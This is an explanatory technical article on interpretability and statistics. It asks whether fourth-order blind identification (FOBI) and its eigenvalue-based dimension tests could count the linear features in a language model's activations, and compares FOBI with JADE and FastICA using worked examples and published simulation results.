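# Can fourth-order blind identification estimate how many linear features a model's activations contain?

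## What does it mean to count the features in a model's activations?

Fourth-order blind identification (FOBI) is a 1989 statistical method for separating signals that an observer receives only as sums. Statisticians have since used it to build tests that estimate how many signals a data set contains. Similarly, a language model seems to represent a great many concepts in a comparatively short list of numbers, and nobody knows how many concepts there are. Whether FOBI could help depends on what those numbers are and what it means to count the concepts in them.

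A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of p numbers for every token, called an activation vector, which later layers use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of such internals in order to evaluate, predict and control what a model does. Much of the field works with linear features. A linear feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", that corresponds to a fixed direction in the p-dimensional activation space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends along that direction.

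*Math for AI safety* (2026) puts the width of a layer in the thousands and the number of concepts a network seems to represent in the millions. A space of p dimensions has room for only p directions at right angles to each other, so the concepts can't all have orthogonal directions. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network uses more feature directions than it has dimensions, and these directions overlap.

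### Three directions in a plane

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. A network that has two dimensions in which to store amounts of red, green and blue can point the three colours at 120 degrees to one another, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The reading for red is how far the stored vector extends along the red direction. Because the directions are not perpendicular, this equals the amount of red minus half the amounts of green and blue.

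*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this example. If only one of the three features is active, its reading is exactly right and the other two are negative. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the errors, so the plane has stored three features perfectly. If all three are active in equal amounts, their directions cancel and the result is indistinguishable from no colour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. If no more than two colours are present at once, each point corresponds to only one combination of colours. Superposition therefore relies on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

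The general form is an additive model:

$$x = As + e$$

Here x is the activation vector, s lists the values of the m features on that input, and A is the p × m mixing matrix, whose columns are the feature directions. The remainder e is the part of x that the features don't explain. In the colour example, A has two rows and three columns. Researchers can collect any number N of samples of x from a trained network, but they can't observe A, s or m. This linear model is also a hypothesis, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues point to recent work in which some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

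### Four different counts

Even granting the additive model, "how many features" could refer to at least four quantities, and they come apart already in the colour plane.

| Quantity | Definition | Value in the colour plane |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions occupied | Dimension of the space the feature directions span; never more than p | 2 |
| Directions represented | Columns of the mixing matrix, m | 3 |
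| Features readable at once | Features that one decoder of a stated kind recovers to a stated accuracy | 3 with a ReLU, if the features are rare enough; 0 with a linear decoder, if the standard is 90% of each feature's variance |
| Dictionary width | Number of directions in a model that a researcher fits to the activations | Whatever the researcher chose |

The table entry is zero because no linear readout can explain more than two thirds of any feature's variance when the three features are independent and equally variable. This limit arises because two dimensions must account for the variation of all three features.

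*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that this gap persists at scale. It separates linear representation (activations are weighted sums of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover each feature's value). With a nonlinear decoder, a layer width proportional to the maximum number of features active at once is enough, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas with linear probes the width has to grow roughly with the square of that number. Superposition is possible under both definitions, since m can be exponentially large in p either way, but a layer of a given width can represent far fewer simultaneously active features if linear probes must read them. The number of features "readable at once" therefore depends on the decoder as well as the network. It also differs from L, the average number of features active on one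 input.

The number that interpretability papers report most often is dictionary width, usually the width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rebuilds activations as sparse sums of learned directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. In each SAE, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token. The share of dead directions, meaning those that never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, was 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. These percentages imply roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live directions, so the live count kept growing with dictionary size instead of leveling off at the true m.

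An independent estimate of m would be useful in practice. Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws, which relate training loss to compute, to guide how they divided their compute between the number of directions and the number of training steps. This is sensible, but it makes the number of directions depend on how much compute is available. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, which took 4 to 16 billion training tokens per SAE and, in total, more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

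An estimate of m would also let us estimate what fraction of the model's features a dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete, and they found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. Someone who searches such a dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds nothing cannot tell whether the feature is missing from the model or only from the dictionary. The failed search would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the feature if the dictionary held 90% of the model's features than if it held 5%.

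### Speakers and microphones

Signal processing has a name for recovering s from x without knowing A: blind source separation. The stock example, which *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (2025) sets out, has two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, with weights that depend on the distances. Suppose the recordings are

$$x_1 = s_1 + 0.5\,s_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.5\,s_1 + s_2.$$

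Anyone who knows the weights can isolate the first speaker by subtraction, since $x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 = 0.75\,s_1$. The separation is "blind" when one has only the recordings.

In a model's activations, each of the p coordinates is like a microphone and each feature is like a speaker. Superposition means there are more speakers than microphones, so subtracting recordings from one another can't remove every voice but one. Independent component analysis (ICA), the standard family of methods for this problem, classically assumes as many microphones as speakers, which superposition violates.

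ICA doesn't need the weights because it assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help you predict the others. If one token in 20 is French and one in 100 concerns bridges, independence means that one in 2,000 is both. *A Robustness Analysis of Blind Source Separation* (2023) notes that people in a shared conversation violate this assumption, since they respond to one another. Features probably violate it too ("French" and "mentions Paris" surely occur together more often than they would by chance), and how badly is an empirical question. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that, under independence and some further conditions, the data determine the sources up to their order, scale and sign, none of which affects a count.

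The usual first step is whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the data zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations. For example, if two zero-mean coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, with variances 3.2 and 0.8, so dividing each by its standard deviation whitens the data. In the classical case, where there are as many sources as coordinates, unmixing the whitened data requires finding only a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

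Means and correlations cannot determine the rotation, because rotating whitened data leaves them unchanged. If the sources are Gaussian (bell-shaped), nothing else can determine it either, because the cloud of points is perfectly round and every rotation gives the same distribution. ICA therefore relies on departures from the Gaussian shape. FOBI measures these with fourth powers, hence "fourth-order".

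### Why rare features stand out

The simplest fourth-order measure is excess kurtosis. To compute it, one subtracts a variable's mean, divides by its standard deviation, averages the fourth power of the result and subtracts 3. A fair coin scored +1 or −1 gives 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible value. Forré lists −6/5 for a uniform distribution, 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails.

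Now take a feature that is either on or off, with value 1 on a fraction a of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its variance is a(1 − a), and its fourth moment about the mean is

$$a(1-a)^4 + (1-a)a^4 = a(1-a)\,[1 - 3a(1-a)].$$

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1 - 6a(1-a)}{a(1-a)},$$

which is close to 1/a when a is small. A feature active on one token in ten scores 5.1, on one in a hundred 95, and on one in a thousand 995. The reason is that a rare activation lies very far from the mean in units of the standard deviation, about ten standard deviations at one token in a hundred, and the fourth power magnifies that distance much more than the rarity discounts it.

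A feature's exact excess kurtosis depends on the values it takes when it is on. A *Bernoulli-Gaussian* source is usually zero and otherwise takes a Gaussian value. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses this kind of source to connect ICA with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. If the Gaussian value has mean zero, the excess kurtosis is 3/a − 3, where a is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is on. For a feature that is on for one token in a hundred, that is 297.

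However, a fourth-order count can miss some non-Gaussian features. The on/off formula gives zero excess kurtosis at a ≈ 0.21 and a ≈ 0.79, so a feature active on about a fifth of tokens has the same excess kurtosis as a Gaussian, even though its distribution is very different. Forré gives another example, a three-valued variable with zero kurtosis. Features this common are presumably a small minority in a language model, but some properties of text, such as being inside a quotation or a block of code, could plausibly occur at close to this rate in some data sets.

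To see what happens when features mix, one needs cumulants, which are combinations of moments that add up over independent sources. The fourth cumulant is the fourth moment about the mean minus three times the squared variance, and excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. Each ±1 coin has a fourth cumulant of −2, so the sum of two independent coins has −4; the sum has variance 2, and its excess kurtosis is −4/4 = −1. Mixing has halved the departure from the Gaussian. For independent sources $s_j$ with unit variance, and weights $w_j$ whose squares sum to 1, the rule is

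$$\text{kurt}\Big(\sum_j w_j s_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j^4\,\text{kurt}(s_j).$$

A feature that is active one time in a hundred has an excess kurtosis of 95, but an equal blend of 100 such features has an excess kurtosis of only 0.95. A direction that isolates one rare feature should therefore look strongly non-Gaussian, while an arbitrary direction that blends many should look nearly Gaussian. Liu and Han observed this pattern in real activations, where the directions in public SAEs were substantially more non-Gaussian than random ones, although SAE training never optimises for non-Gaussianity.

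### What FOBI offers

Several ICA methods use this contrast. FOBI is appealing because it needs no search. It has a closed-form solution, which involves whitening the data and then computing the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a single matrix. It doesn't require training a dictionary or choosing a width in advance. *Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data* (2020) describes FOBI as one of the earliest ICA methods and still popular, because it is quick to compute and statisticians understand its properties well.

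It also comes with formal tests for a count. *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for subspace dimension* (2016) assumes that some of the p components are non-Gaussian signal and the rest are Gaussian noise, and develops tests for how many are signal. *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for the dimension of the non-Gaussian subspace* (2017) addresses the same problem. An SAE has no comparable test, since its width is set in advance. However, the signal dimension can only range from 0 to p. It is a count of occupied dimensions, whereas the number that interpretability researchers most want is m.

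Nobody seems to have tried the tests on a network's activations. Three searches of preprints, two of them limited to work since June 2025, found no such study, though they could easily have missed a blog post or an unpublished experiment. In the nearest published work, Liu and Han ran a different ICA algorithm, FastICA, on three language models to find interpretable directions. They set the number of components themselves.

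## How does fourth-order blind identification separate mixed signals?

Jean-François Cardoso published FOBI in 1989, and the method is simple enough that at least one group has since reinvented it. As Nordhausen and Virta (2019) point out in *An overview of properties and extensions of FOBI*, Spurek and colleagues proposed a supposedly new ICA method in 2018 that was in fact FOBI. It takes N samples of x and has six steps:

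1. Subtract the mean from every sample.
2. Whiten the result. Call each whitened vector y.
3. For each y, form the outer product yyᵀ, a p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is $y_i y_j$.
4. Multiply that matrix by the squared length of y, which is $\|y\|^2 = y_1^2 + \dots + y_p^2$.
5. Average over all samples. The result is the FOBI matrix, R.
6. Compute the eigenvectors of R, which are the directions that R stretches without turning. The extent of y along each eigenvector is the estimate of one source.

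In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \|y_n\|^2\, y_n y_n^{\top}.$$

The weight in step 4 makes the separation possible. Without it, the average of yyᵀ would be the identity matrix, because y has been whitened, and every direction is an eigenvector of the identity. With the weight, long vectors count for more. A source with heavy tails occasionally produces a very long vector along its own direction, so R has a large eigenvalue for that direction, while a source with light tails gives a small one.

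### Why the eigenvectors point at the sources

Suppose that x = As exactly, with p independent sources and an invertible mixing matrix. We can scale each source to mean zero and variance one, since A can absorb the scale. The covariance of x is then AAᵀ, and whitening gives

$$y = (AA^{\top})^{-1/2}A\,s = Qs.$$

Multiplying out shows that QQᵀ is the identity, so Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Rotations preserve length, so y is exactly as long as s. With unlimited data, therefore,

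$$R = Q\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 s s^{\top}\big]\;Q^{\top}.$$

Now consider the matrix in the middle. Its entry for two different sources i and j is the sum over k of $\mathbb{E}[s_k^2 s_i s_j]$. In every term of that sum, at least one of $s_i$ and $s_j$ appears only to the first power. That source is independent of everything else in the term and has mean zero, so the term vanishes. The matrix is diagonal, and its i-th diagonal entry is

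$$\mathbb{E}[s_i^4] + \sum_{k\neq i}\mathbb{E}[s_k^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i^2] = (\kappa_i + 3) + (p-1) = p + 2 + \kappa_i,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the excess kurtosis of source i. So the eigenvectors of R are the columns of Q, which are the source directions in whitened space, and each eigenvalue is p + 2 plus the excess kurtosis of one source. (Some software divides R by p + 2, so that a Gaussian source has eigenvalue 1.)

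*Independent component analysis for tensor-valued data* (Virta, Li and colleagues, 2016) summarises the method as standardisation followed by rotation. The covariance matrix determines the standardisation, and the length-weighted matrix determines the rotation.

The proof also covers fewer than p sources if Gaussian noise fills the remaining dimensions. Those dimensions have zero excess kurtosis, so their eigenvalues equal p + 2, the value that eigenvalue tests check for. With more than p sources, the proof fails at the second step because Q has more columns than rows and no longer preserves length.

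### An example with two sources

Let $s_1$ follow an exponential distribution and $s_2$ a uniform one, both scaled to mean zero and variance one. Their excess kurtoses are 6 and −1.2. A rotation of about 37 degrees mixes them:

$$y_1 = 0.8\,s_1 - 0.6\,s_2, \qquad y_2 = 0.6\,s_1 + 0.8\,s_2.$$

On a sample where $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the observer receives y = (2.2, 0.4). Its squared length is 5, the same as that of (2, −1), so this sample adds five times its outer product to the sum. Over many samples the average approaches

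$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 7.408 & 3.456 \\ 3.456 & 5.392 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix follow from its trace, here 12.8, and its determinant, here 28. They solve λ² − 12.8λ + 28 = 0, which gives λ = 10 and λ = 2.8. Subtracting p + 2 = 4 leaves 6 and −1.2, the two kurtoses. The eigenvectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and projecting onto them undoes the mixing:

$$0.8\,y_1 + 0.6\,y_2 = s_1, \qquad -0.6\,y_1 + 0.8\,y_2 = s_2.$$

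The observer did not need to know the angle or the two distributions. With finite data, the answer is slightly off. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues, 2015) derives formulas for the size of this error. For this pair of sources, the formulas imply that with 1,000 samples each estimated source contains roughly 0.06 times the other source.

### Sources with equal kurtosis

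With a second exponential source in place of the uniform one, both eigenvalues are 10, so R is ten times the identity and every direction is an eigenvector. FOBI can then whiten the data but can't separate the sources. With two exponentials and one uniform source in three dimensions, the eigenvalues are 11, 11 and 3.8. FOBI then recovers the uniform source and the plane containing the two exponentials, but not their directions within that plane. Miettinen and colleagues state that in general, FOBI finds one subspace for each distinct kurtosis value, so it recovers every source individually only if all the kurtoses differ.

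This weakness comes from the matrix R, not from kurtosis itself. By the earlier rule for blends, a direction with weights $w_j$ on the sources has excess kurtosis $\sum_j w_j^4\kappa_j$. The value of R in that direction is $p + 2 + \sum_j w_j^2\kappa_j$, which uses the squares of the weights instead of their fourth powers. Since the squares sum to 1, a blend of equally kurtotic sources has the same value as any one of them, even though its kurtosis is lower. For example, an equal mix of two exponential sources has excess kurtosis 3, while each source has 6.

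In real data, exact ties hardly matter but near ties do, because sampling error can turn the eigenvectors freely within a nearly tied subspace. Miettinen and colleagues give the variance of the coefficient with which source l leaks into the estimate of source k. For large N it is

$$\frac{\sum_{j\neq k,l}(\kappa_j+2)\;+\;\sigma_k^2-(\kappa_k+3)^2\;+\;\sigma_l^2-6\kappa_l-9}{N\,(\kappa_k-\kappa_l)^2},$$

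where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of $s_k^3$. Halving the gap between two kurtoses quadruples the number of samples needed.

The paper doesn't consider rare on/off features, but the formula applies to them. Suppose that p such features are all about equally rare, that L of them are on at once on average, and that two of them differ in frequency by a small fraction δ. Their kurtoses are close to the reciprocals of their frequencies, and the variance comes to approximately

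$$\frac{1+L}{N\delta^2}.$$

As an example, a model might have 1,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, each on for about one token in 100, so L is 10. To keep the typical leakage between two features at 0.1, FOBI needs about 110,000 samples if their frequencies differ by 10%, 11 million if they differ by 1%, and 1.1 billion if they differ by 0.1%. If the frequencies were spread evenly between one token in 100 and one in 50, each frequency would differ from the next closest by 0.1% or less.

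With thousands of features, FOBI would probably sort directions by rarity without isolating many individual features. It could easily tell a feature that is on for one token in 100 (kurtosis 95) from one that is on for one in 1,000 (kurtosis 995), but where hundreds of features have similar frequencies, its eigenvectors would be arbitrary blends of them. Blends can be detected by comparing each eigenvalue with the kurtosis of the component along its eigenvector, because the eigenvalue depends on the squares of the feature weights and the kurtosis depends on their fourth powers. For example, if an eigenvalue exceeds p + 2 by 95 but the component's measured kurtosis is only 0.95, the component is a blend of about 100 features.

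FOBI can count non-Gaussian dimensions under weaker conditions than it needs to separate the sources. *Non-Gaussian component analysis* (2020), which develops tests on the eigenvalues, gives distinct kurtoses as the condition for recovering individual sources. But two non-Gaussian features with the same kurtosis still produce two eigenvalues far from p + 2, so both can be counted.

### How JADE and FastICA avoid the problem

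*Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data* reports that statisticians consider the distinct-kurtosis condition highly restrictive. Joint approximate diagonalisation of eigenmatrices (JADE), which Cardoso and Souloumiac published in 1993, relaxes it by using more of the fourth-order information. Where FOBI weights each outer product by the squared length of y, JADE uses every product $y_i y_j$ as a weight in turn. After subtraction of the values that Gaussian data would give, this yields p² matrices of fourth cumulants:

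$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[y_i y_j\, y y^{\top}\big] - (\text{Gaussian part}).$$

If the sources are independent, the rotation that reveals them makes all of these matrices diagonal at once. FOBI's matrix is the sum of $C_{11}, C_{22}, \dots, C_{pp}$, plus p + 2 times the identity. Adding these matrices loses information. For the two exponentials mixed by the same rotation as before, $C_{11}$ has eigenvalues 6 × 0.64 = 3.84 and 6 × 0.36 = 2.16, and $C_{22}$ has the same two values, swapped between the two source directions. Either matrix alone reveals the source directions, but their sum doesn't, because it has eigenvalue 6 in every direction.

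In a finite sample, no rotation makes all p² matrices exactly diagonal, so JADE chooses the one that minimizes the sum of their squared off-diagonal entries. It works with any number of sources sharing a kurtosis value, provided that at most one source has zero kurtosis. But it needs p² matrices of p² entries each. At p = 1,000 that is 10¹² numbers before allowing for symmetries, compared with one million for FOBI. Miettinen and colleagues call JADE impractical when there are many components. k-JADE reduces the computation by starting from the FOBI solution and using only the matrices whose two indices differ by less than k. It should match JADE's accuracy as long as no more than k sources share a kurtosis value. If hundreds of features have nearly equal kurtosis, k has to be in the hundreds and much of that reduction is lost.

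Another way to break ties is to choose the weights at random. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, multiply each kurtosis by a random number that depends on the source's direction, so that even identical sources get different eigenvalues. Some of those eigenvalues will still be close by chance. *Max vs Min* (Vempala and Xiao, 2014) illustrates this with n random draws from a Gaussian, where the smallest gap between neighbours is about 1/n². For n = 1,000 that is about a millionth, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. The largest gap is much wider, so Vempala and Xiao split the eigenvectors into two groups at that point and repeat the procedure inside each group with new random weights.

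FastICA, the algorithm that Liu and Han applied to language models, finds the rotation by searching for a direction w in which the data look as non-Gaussian as possible, instead of using eigenvectors. In the version based on kurtosis, each step replaces w with the average of $(w\cdot y)^3 y$ minus 3w, then rescales it to length 1. Before the rescaling, this changes the weight $w_i$ on each source to $\kappa_i w_i^3$. Cubing favours whichever weight is already largest, so the method works even when the sources have equal kurtosis. With two exponential sources and starting weights of (0.8, 0.6), the weights become (0.92, 0.39), then (0.997, 0.075), then (1.000, 0.0004).

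The one-at-a-time version of FastICA finds a source, restricts the search to directions perpendicular to it and repeats, so early errors carry over into later sources. The parallel version updates all p directions together and makes them perpendicular after each step, which spreads the errors out. Unlike FOBI, both versions need a starting point, and their search can fail. Auddy and Yuan show that in high dimensions a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to every source. With a finite sample, the function that FastICA maximizes also has many local maxima that correspond to no source. Trying new random starts doesn't solve this, because the number of attempts required grows exponentially with the dimension.

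### Relative accuracy

Miettinen and colleagues compared the four methods on pairs of sources from five distributions. Their measure adds up the variances of the two leakage coefficients, multiplied by N, so lower is better. These are some of their results, with the FOBI figures being exact when there are only two sources:

| Pair of sources | FastICA, one at a time | FastICA, parallel | FOBI | JADE |
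|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, uniform | 11.00 | 7.69 | 7.69 | 10.17 |
| Exponential, logistic | 11.00 | 8.52 | 19.18 | 10.22 |
| Exponential, Gaussian | 11.00 | 11.33 | 11.33 | 11.00 |
| Exponential, exponential | 11.00 | 5.50 | infinite | 5.50 |
| Uniform, uniform | 1.86 | 0.93 | infinite | 0.93 |

They conclude that JADE and parallel FastICA do best in most cases. FOBI is never more accurate than parallel FastICA and is equally accurate only in special cases, such as two sources whose kurtoses have opposite signs. *Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data* says that FOBI is never superior to JADE for large samples, but the first row of the table is a counterexample, since FOBI beats JADE there with one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed source.

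That exception is of little use for rare features, which all have large positive kurtosis. The small table also doesn't show that FOBI's leakage between two sources grows with the number of other sources and with their kurtoses, which is why (1 + L)/(Nδ²) contains L. For the other three methods, the leakage depends only on the two sources involved. For two equally rare on/off features, the corresponding formula for JADE gives a variance of exactly 1/(4N), regardless of their frequency or the other features. In the earlier example with a 1% difference in frequency, FOBI's variance is about 110,000/N, roughly 440,000 times as large. Both formulas assume a very large N for a fixed p, so this ratio shouldn't be taken literally at realistic sample sizes.

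FOBI's main advantage is therefore its speed. *Independent component analysis for multivariate functional data* (2017) reaches the same conclusion when comparing FOBI with JADE.

### Outliers

Fourth powers make all of these methods sensitive to extreme values, and FOBI does nothing to limit their effect. A whitened vector of length r adds r⁴/N to R along its own direction. With p = 1,000, a typical vector has a length of about 32. In a sample of one million, a single vector ten times that long adds about 10,000 to R along its direction, whereas a genuine feature that is on for one token in 100 adds only 95.

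Heinonen and Virta (2025), in *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis*, compared the covariance and FOBI matrices with a pair of outlier-resistant replacements. In simulations with 15 variables, the standard pair did clearly worse once noise replaced 5% of the samples. They also used both pairs to draw graphs of cause and effect from 442 diabetes patients' records. The two graphs largely matched on the original data. After strong noise replaced 10% of the patients' records, only two of the original connections remained in the standard graph, while most remained in the resistant one.

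Leyder, Raymaekers and colleagues (2025) didn't test FOBI in *Independent Component Analysis by Robust Distance Correlation*, but they found that related methods are also sensitive to outliers. When they replaced 10% of the samples with a distant cluster, most methods did no better than a random guess at the mixing matrix, including FastICA, even with the measure of non-Gaussianity that best resists outliers. In a sound recording with three sources and 500 time points, removing one outlying observation cut FastICA's error from 0.49 to 0.27, where a random guess scores around 0.4.

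Using a robust covariance estimate in the whitening step isn't enough to make FOBI robust, and *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods* (2014) calls this approach naive. Both matrices that FOBI uses must be diagonal whenever the sources are independent, and many robust estimators don't have this property. Heinonen and Virta restore it by using differences between pairs of samples instead of the samples themselves. A million samples have about 500 billion pairs, but Heinonen and Virta suggest that a subset might be enough.

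Sparse features pose a more basic difficulty because the signal itself consists of rare, extreme values. An estimator that gives less weight to unusually long vectors may also suppress the features that FOBI is supposed to find. Leyder and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for robust methods in general. They recommend running both a robust and a classical method and, if the results differ, examining the extreme points to decide whether they are contamination or structure. This is at least feasible with a language model, since each extreme vector comes from a known token in a known text.

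## How do the order-determination tests turn eigenvalues into a count?

With unlimited data, we could count the signals by counting the eigenvalues of R that differ from p + 2, the eigenvalue of every Gaussian direction. With N samples, every eigenvalue has some sampling error, so we have to decide which deviations from p + 2 are too large to be explained by it. Statisticians call this problem order determination. *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for the dimension of the non-Gaussian subspace*, by Klaus Nordhausen, Hannu Oja, David Tyler and Joni Virta, presents the FOBI tests for it.

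### The non-Gaussian component model

The tests assume that each sample has the form

$$x = Az + b,$$

where A is an invertible p × p matrix, b is a constant vector, and z has mean zero, unit variances and no correlations. The vector z consists of two parts that are independent of each other: a signal part $z_1$ with q coordinates and a noise part $z_2$ with p − q coordinates. The noise part is Gaussian. The signal part isn't Gaussian in any direction, since a Gaussian direction would belong to the noise. The number q is the signal dimension, and it is what the tests estimate.

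This is a weaker model than the one behind ICA, because the coordinates of $z_1$ may depend on one another. To see why the method still works, consider the FOBI matrix of z, which has the same eigenvalues as R. The entries that pair a signal coordinate with a noise coordinate are all zero, because the two parts are independent and have mean zero. The block for the noise coordinates is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|z_1\|^2\big]\,I + \mathbb{E}\big[\|z_2\|^2 z_2 z_2^{\top}\big] = q\,I + (p-q+2)\,I = (p+2)\,I.$$

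This calculation does not require the components of $z_1$ to be independent, so the noise contributes p − q eigenvalues of exactly p + 2 no matter how the signals depend on one another.

The tests count dimensions, not sources. In one of their simulations, Nordhausen and colleagues scatter points in the shape of the Greek letter μ in one plane and, independently, in the shape of Ω in another. One could reasonably say that these data have two sources, but the correct answer for the test is 4. The count can also be lower than the number of features, since the three features in the colour plane can never produce a count above 2.

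### The test statistic

The null hypothesis "the signal dimension is k" states that exactly p − k eigenvalues of R equal p + 2. To test it, one finds the p − k sample eigenvalues closest to p + 2 and averages their squared distances from that value:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{p-k}\sum_{i=1}^{p-k}\big(\lambda_{(i)} - (p+2)\big)^2.$$

Here $\lambda_{(1)}$ is the closest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{(2)}$ the next closest, and so on. A large $T_k$ means at least one of the supposed noise directions doesn't look Gaussian.

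*Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for subspace dimension*, a companion paper by three of the same statisticians, mixes six grey-scale images of 130 × 130 pixels. One shows a cat, one shows a forest road, and four contain only Gaussian noise. Each pixel is a sample, so p = 6 and N = 16,900, and the Gaussian eigenvalue is therefore 8. The two largest eigenvalues of R are 9.00 and 8.27, and the other four lie between 7.92 and 8.04. For k = 1, the test sets aside 9.00, and the other five eigenvalues give $T_1$ = 0.016, nearly all of it due to 8.27. For k = 2, it also sets aside 8.27, and the remaining four give $T_2$ = 0.002.

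Whether 0.002 is small enough depends on how much $T_k$ varies by chance. Nordhausen and colleagues prove that if k is the true dimension, then for large N the quantity $N(p-k)T_k$ has approximately the distribution

$$2v\,\chi^2_{(p-k-1)(p-k+2)/2} + \big(2v + 4(p-k)\big)\,\chi^2_1, \qquad v = \mathrm{Var}\big(\|z\|^2\big) + 8.$$

A chi-squared variable $\chi^2_d$ is a sum of d squared independent standard Gaussians, and the two in this formula are independent. The first term comes from the spread of the noise eigenvalues around their average, and the second comes from the distance between that average and p + 2. The constant v can be estimated as the sum of the eigenvalues of R, minus p², plus 8. A test at the 5% level rejects k if $N(p-k)T_k$ exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution.

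Taking the mean of the distribution gives a rule of thumb. When k is correct, the average value of $T_k$ is about

$$\frac{v\,(p-k+1) + 4}{N}.$$

For the images, v is about 21, so with k = 2 the noise eigenvalues should typically differ from 8 by about 0.08. The eigenvalue of 8.27 is therefore a clear signal, while 7.92 is within the typical range for noise. All four versions of the test in the companion paper reject the hypothesis of one signal, with p-values of at most 0.002, and accept the hypothesis of two, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.21.

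If the signals are independent, v equals 2p + 8 plus the sum of their excess kurtoses. Heavy-tailed signals move their own eigenvalues far from p + 2, but they also increase v, which makes the noise eigenvalues less precise and can hide a weaker signal.

### From a series of tests to an estimate

Each test only accepts or rejects one value of k. The simplest way to get an estimate is to test k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, and take the first value that the test accepts. If k is smaller than the true dimension q, at least one signal eigenvalue remains in the average, so $T_k$ converges to a positive constant and $N(p-k)T_k$ grows in proportion to N. The probability that the test rejects therefore approaches 1. If k = q, the test rejects at the chosen rate, such as 5%. If k is larger than q, the test tends to reject less often than that, because $T_k$ can also leave out the noise eigenvalues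 that happen to lie furthest from p + 2.

With a fixed 5% level, this procedure would overestimate the count in about 5% of data sets, no matter how large N became. For the estimate to be consistent, meaning that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 as N grows, the critical value for $N(p-k)T_k$ must grow with N, but more slowly than N. One simple choice in the companion paper is to shrink the significance level in proportion to 1/N.

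Testing one count at a time, upward from zero, could take a thousand tests in a thousand dimensions. A binary search, which halves the range of candidates at each step, needs about ten. Una Radojicic and Klaus Nordhausen compared the two methods in *Non-Gaussian component analysis*, using simulated data with three signals and six noise dimensions. Testing one count at a time looked slightly more accurate.

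### The bootstrap version

The chi-squared formula treats the noise directions as if one knew them in advance. In practice one has to estimate them from the same data, and in small samples the error in that estimate matters. Nordhausen and colleagues therefore also propose a bootstrap test, which builds artificial data sets that resemble the real one but satisfy the null hypothesis. For a given k it goes as follows:

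1. Compute R and $T_k$ from the data. Take the eigenvectors for the p − k eigenvalues closest to p + 2 as the noise directions, and the rest as the signal directions.
2. Draw N samples from the data with replacement, so that some samples appear several times and others not at all.
3. In each drawn sample, keep the signal part and replace the noise part with fresh Gaussian noise of the same covariance.
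4. Run FOBI on this artificial data set and compute its $T_k$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 M times.
6. Count how many of the M artificial values are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by M + 1. This is the p-value.

Step 3 keeps each sample's signal part whole, which preserves any dependence among the signals. Someone who is confident that the signals are independent can instead resample each signal coordinate separately. The companion paper used M = 200 in its simulations and found that raising M to 500 made a negligible difference.

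### How well the tests work in simulations

Nordhausen and colleagues tried both tests on three kinds of data, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each sample size. The first has three Gaussian clusters in six dimensions, with 10%, 40% and 50% of the points. The three cluster centres span a plane, so the signal dimension is 2. The second is the pair of Greek letters with three noise dimensions. The third has three independent signals (exponential, squared Gaussian and uniform) and three noise dimensions. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each test rejected the stated dimension at the 5% level, with the asymptotic test before the slash and the bootstrap test after it.

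| Data | Dimension tested | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters, p = 6 | 1 (too small) | 4.0 / 12.8 | 14.9 / 25.2 | 40.3 / 46.6 | 95.0 / 95.0 |
| | 2 (true) | 0.3 / 3.1 | 0.4 / 5.8 | 2.7 / 6.8 | 4.0 / 5.9 |
| Two letters, p = 7 | 3 (too small) | 57.7 / 32.8 | 99.7 / 96.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
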